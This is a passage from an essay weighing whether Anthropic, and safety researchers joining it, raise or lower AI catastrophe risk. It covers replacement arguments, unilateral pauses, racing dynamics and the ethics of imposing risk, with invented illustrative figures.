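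The safest lab can still raise total risk. Suppose a rival on its own has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic enters with a 2% chance of causing one, and the rival hurries in response, which raises its chance to 11%. Total risk is now higher than before Anthropic entered, even though Anthropic is much safer than the rival. A safety ranking is still useful to a customer, government department or engineer choosing between existing labs, although each choice also helps the chosen lab get ahead.

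### Whether one more employee helps

Carlsmith says that Anthropic's overall effect doesn't settle whether he should work there. To a first approximation, he thinks, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But the employee's own work may push the other way. In symbols,

employee's net effect = k × L + d

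where *L* is the lab's net effect, *k* is the proportion by which the employee enlarges it, and *d* is the effect of what this particular person does there. If a lab raises risk by 0.4 points and an employee enlarges its effect by a thousandth, the first term is +0.0004. A safety researcher whose own work lowers risk by 0.001 points then lowers it by 0.0006 overall, while an engineer whose work has no special effect on safety raises it by 0.0004.

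Carlsmith says it seems right to him that two safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, work at Anthropic. He also knows people who he thinks do good inside institutions more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

The first term may disappear. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that if you turn down an alignment job at a frontier lab, someone just as skilled who doesn't care about extinction will take it. If so, the lab grows by the same amount whether or not you take the job, and only the difference between your work and your replacement's remains. You could estimate that difference without knowing whether the lab raises or lowers risk.

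Some people doubt that alignment research helps at all. They argue that it speeds labs up and may also prevent warning shots, which are limited accidents that might persuade governments to act. Halberstadt thinks this debate matters for independent researchers but not for jobs that someone else would fill anyway.

This reasoning works better for one person than for a movement. If a hundred of the best safety researchers all refused to join, Anthropic might not find a hundred equally good replacements. An estimate of an employee's effect also has to subtract what the employee would have done elsewhere. A reader of Carlsmith's post, for example, thought he could achieve more as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty.

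Halberstadt adds that resigning has far more influence than never applying. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, contains some evidence for this. In September 2026 the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and Amodei responded by discussing the recent resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. People who decline a job offer are rarely discussed on television. But one famous resignation is weak evidence about the typical one, and people who join intending to leave if things go wrong may find leaving harder than they expected.

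Carlsmith also worries that his move to Anthropic will make people trust the company more than they should, and that it could restrict what he says in public. Under his agreement with the company, he needs approval only for writing specifically about his work there.

### If a global pause is or isn't possible

Another way to narrow the question is to suppose that one of the big unknowns is settled. The essayist Scott Alexander did this for a global pause in AI development, in an argument that Mowshowitz (2026) sets out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander calls efforts to achieve a pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He thinks Plan A is best and worth attempting but will probably fail, so many of the futures in which humanity survives come from Plan C. In those futures, it helps if the leading companies take safety seriously.

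Alexander objects to what he calls SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He says its supporters think safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect others to keep racing, and their safety-minded employees must quit. He thinks this sacrifices Plan C for Plan A, and makes the stronger claim that it also hurts the chances of a pause. Mowshowitz agrees that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone carried it out in full. He finds it unclear whether a small push in that direction would help or hurt, but expects moderate versions to help under both plans.

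The table shows three views of what would happen if Anthropic stopped building frontier models. The figures are invented and show the change in risk in percentage points.

| View | If a pause is achievable | If it isn't | Verdict on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping helps only Plan A | −2.0 | +1.0 | Lowers risk if the chance of an achievable pause is above one third |
| Stopping hurts both plans | +0.5 | +1.0 | Raises risk |
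| Stopping helps both plans | −2.0 | −0.2 | Lowers risk |

Learning whether a pause is achievable would settle the sign of Anthropic's net effect on risk for someone who holds the first view. It wouldn't change the verdicts of people who hold the other two. Even with that answer, the three would still disagree about what stopping does.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He describes Plan C as a race by safety-minded companies to get as far ahead as they can. They pause together just before AI becomes really dangerous, work on making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. He thinks this is functionally the same as a cruder plan to win the race because "we are the good guys". Anyone can reason that way about themselves, and people on both sides of a conflict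 usually do.

Suppose each of four labs believes it would lower risk by 0.3 points if it led, and each lab that speeds up raises risk by 0.1 points. Each lab then thinks speeding up is worth it. But only one can lead, so if all four act on this reasoning and speed up, risk rises by at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points.

Accelerating might still be right for one lab. If the other three will speed up whatever Anthropic does, and Anthropic is the careful one, its acceleration lowers risk by 0.2 points. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the idea that each lab should act as it wants all labs to act. He says some companies seem determined to charge ahead regardless, so they wouldn't match Anthropic's restraint. Alexander, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), answers that he too would much prefer a bargain. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments,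 and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they may fail to agree on one.

### When the lab should withdraw

Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should unilaterally drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it shares freely. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so. He doesn't say how anyone would recognise that time, and one of his readers asked him under what conditions Anthropic should drop out.

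Another comment discussed whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried to withdraw. If they would, knowing the best moment to withdraw would be of little practical use. According to the comment, the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, so investors couldn't simply dismiss him, but a large enough majority of voting shareholders could change the Trust first.

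Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the debate has focused on the wrong kind of withdrawal. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a lab stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments, and resume if nobody follows. During the pause, its staff would move to alignment and product work. One company could define such a pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that fits every lab.

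Supporting a temporary pause requires much less confidence that other labs will follow than supporting a permanent one. Suppose that a permanent stop lowers risk by 2 points if the other labs follow and raises it by 1 point if they don't. It lowers expected risk only if the chance that they follow is above 33%. If a three-month pause has the same benefit but raises risk by only 0.2 points when nobody follows, the threshold falls to 0.2/2.2, or about 9%. The temporary pause has less of an advantage if rivals know it will end and wait for that to happen.

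Irving also denies that companies would accept a conditional pause more readily than an unconditional one. A company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was changing what others did, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. A lab could make this easier by announcing in advance what would count as others following its pause, such as a rival cancelling a training run within three months and letting outsiders check. These points don't depend on whether the lab should have been founded.

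### Whether it is wrong to impose the risk at all

Some people think the net effect is the wrong test because they believe nobody may gamble with everyone's lives without asking, even if the gamble makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. Carlsmith shares part of this view. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the danger of building it. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else will build it anyway, but adds that people can abuse this argument, for instance when they mainly want to be "part of the action".

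Amodei gives a version of the same justification. He argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build the technology, so it is not fixed. When many companies can build it, he says, how they do so matters enormously.

Someone who objects to the gamble itself may find it irrelevant that another company would have gambled more recklessly. We don't usually let people kill one person to stop someone else from killing two. But in that case, the one person loses so that others can gain. If Anthropic lowers the risk of extinction, nearly everyone its models endanger is also safer overall, and might have agreed to the arrangement if asked. The point about the other company is therefore fairly strong when Anthropic's net effect clearly lowers risk. When the sign of that effect is in doubt, nobody can tell these people that they are safer, and it is much less clear that they would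 agree.

By the critics' account, hardly any other company was ready to spend heavily on language models in 2019. "Someone else will do it" was therefore a weaker excuse then than it is in 2026, when several companies are close behind the leader. If the people who used the excuse early helped make it true, it is a better justification for continuing than for having started.

So8res is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. He is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it. People can judge Anthropic by that standard without estimating its net effect. Amodei's calls for legislation and a slower pace count in the company's favour. His failure to give Cooper a plain answer counts against it, because governments are unlikely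 to stop a race if the people in it won't say clearly how dangerous they think it is.
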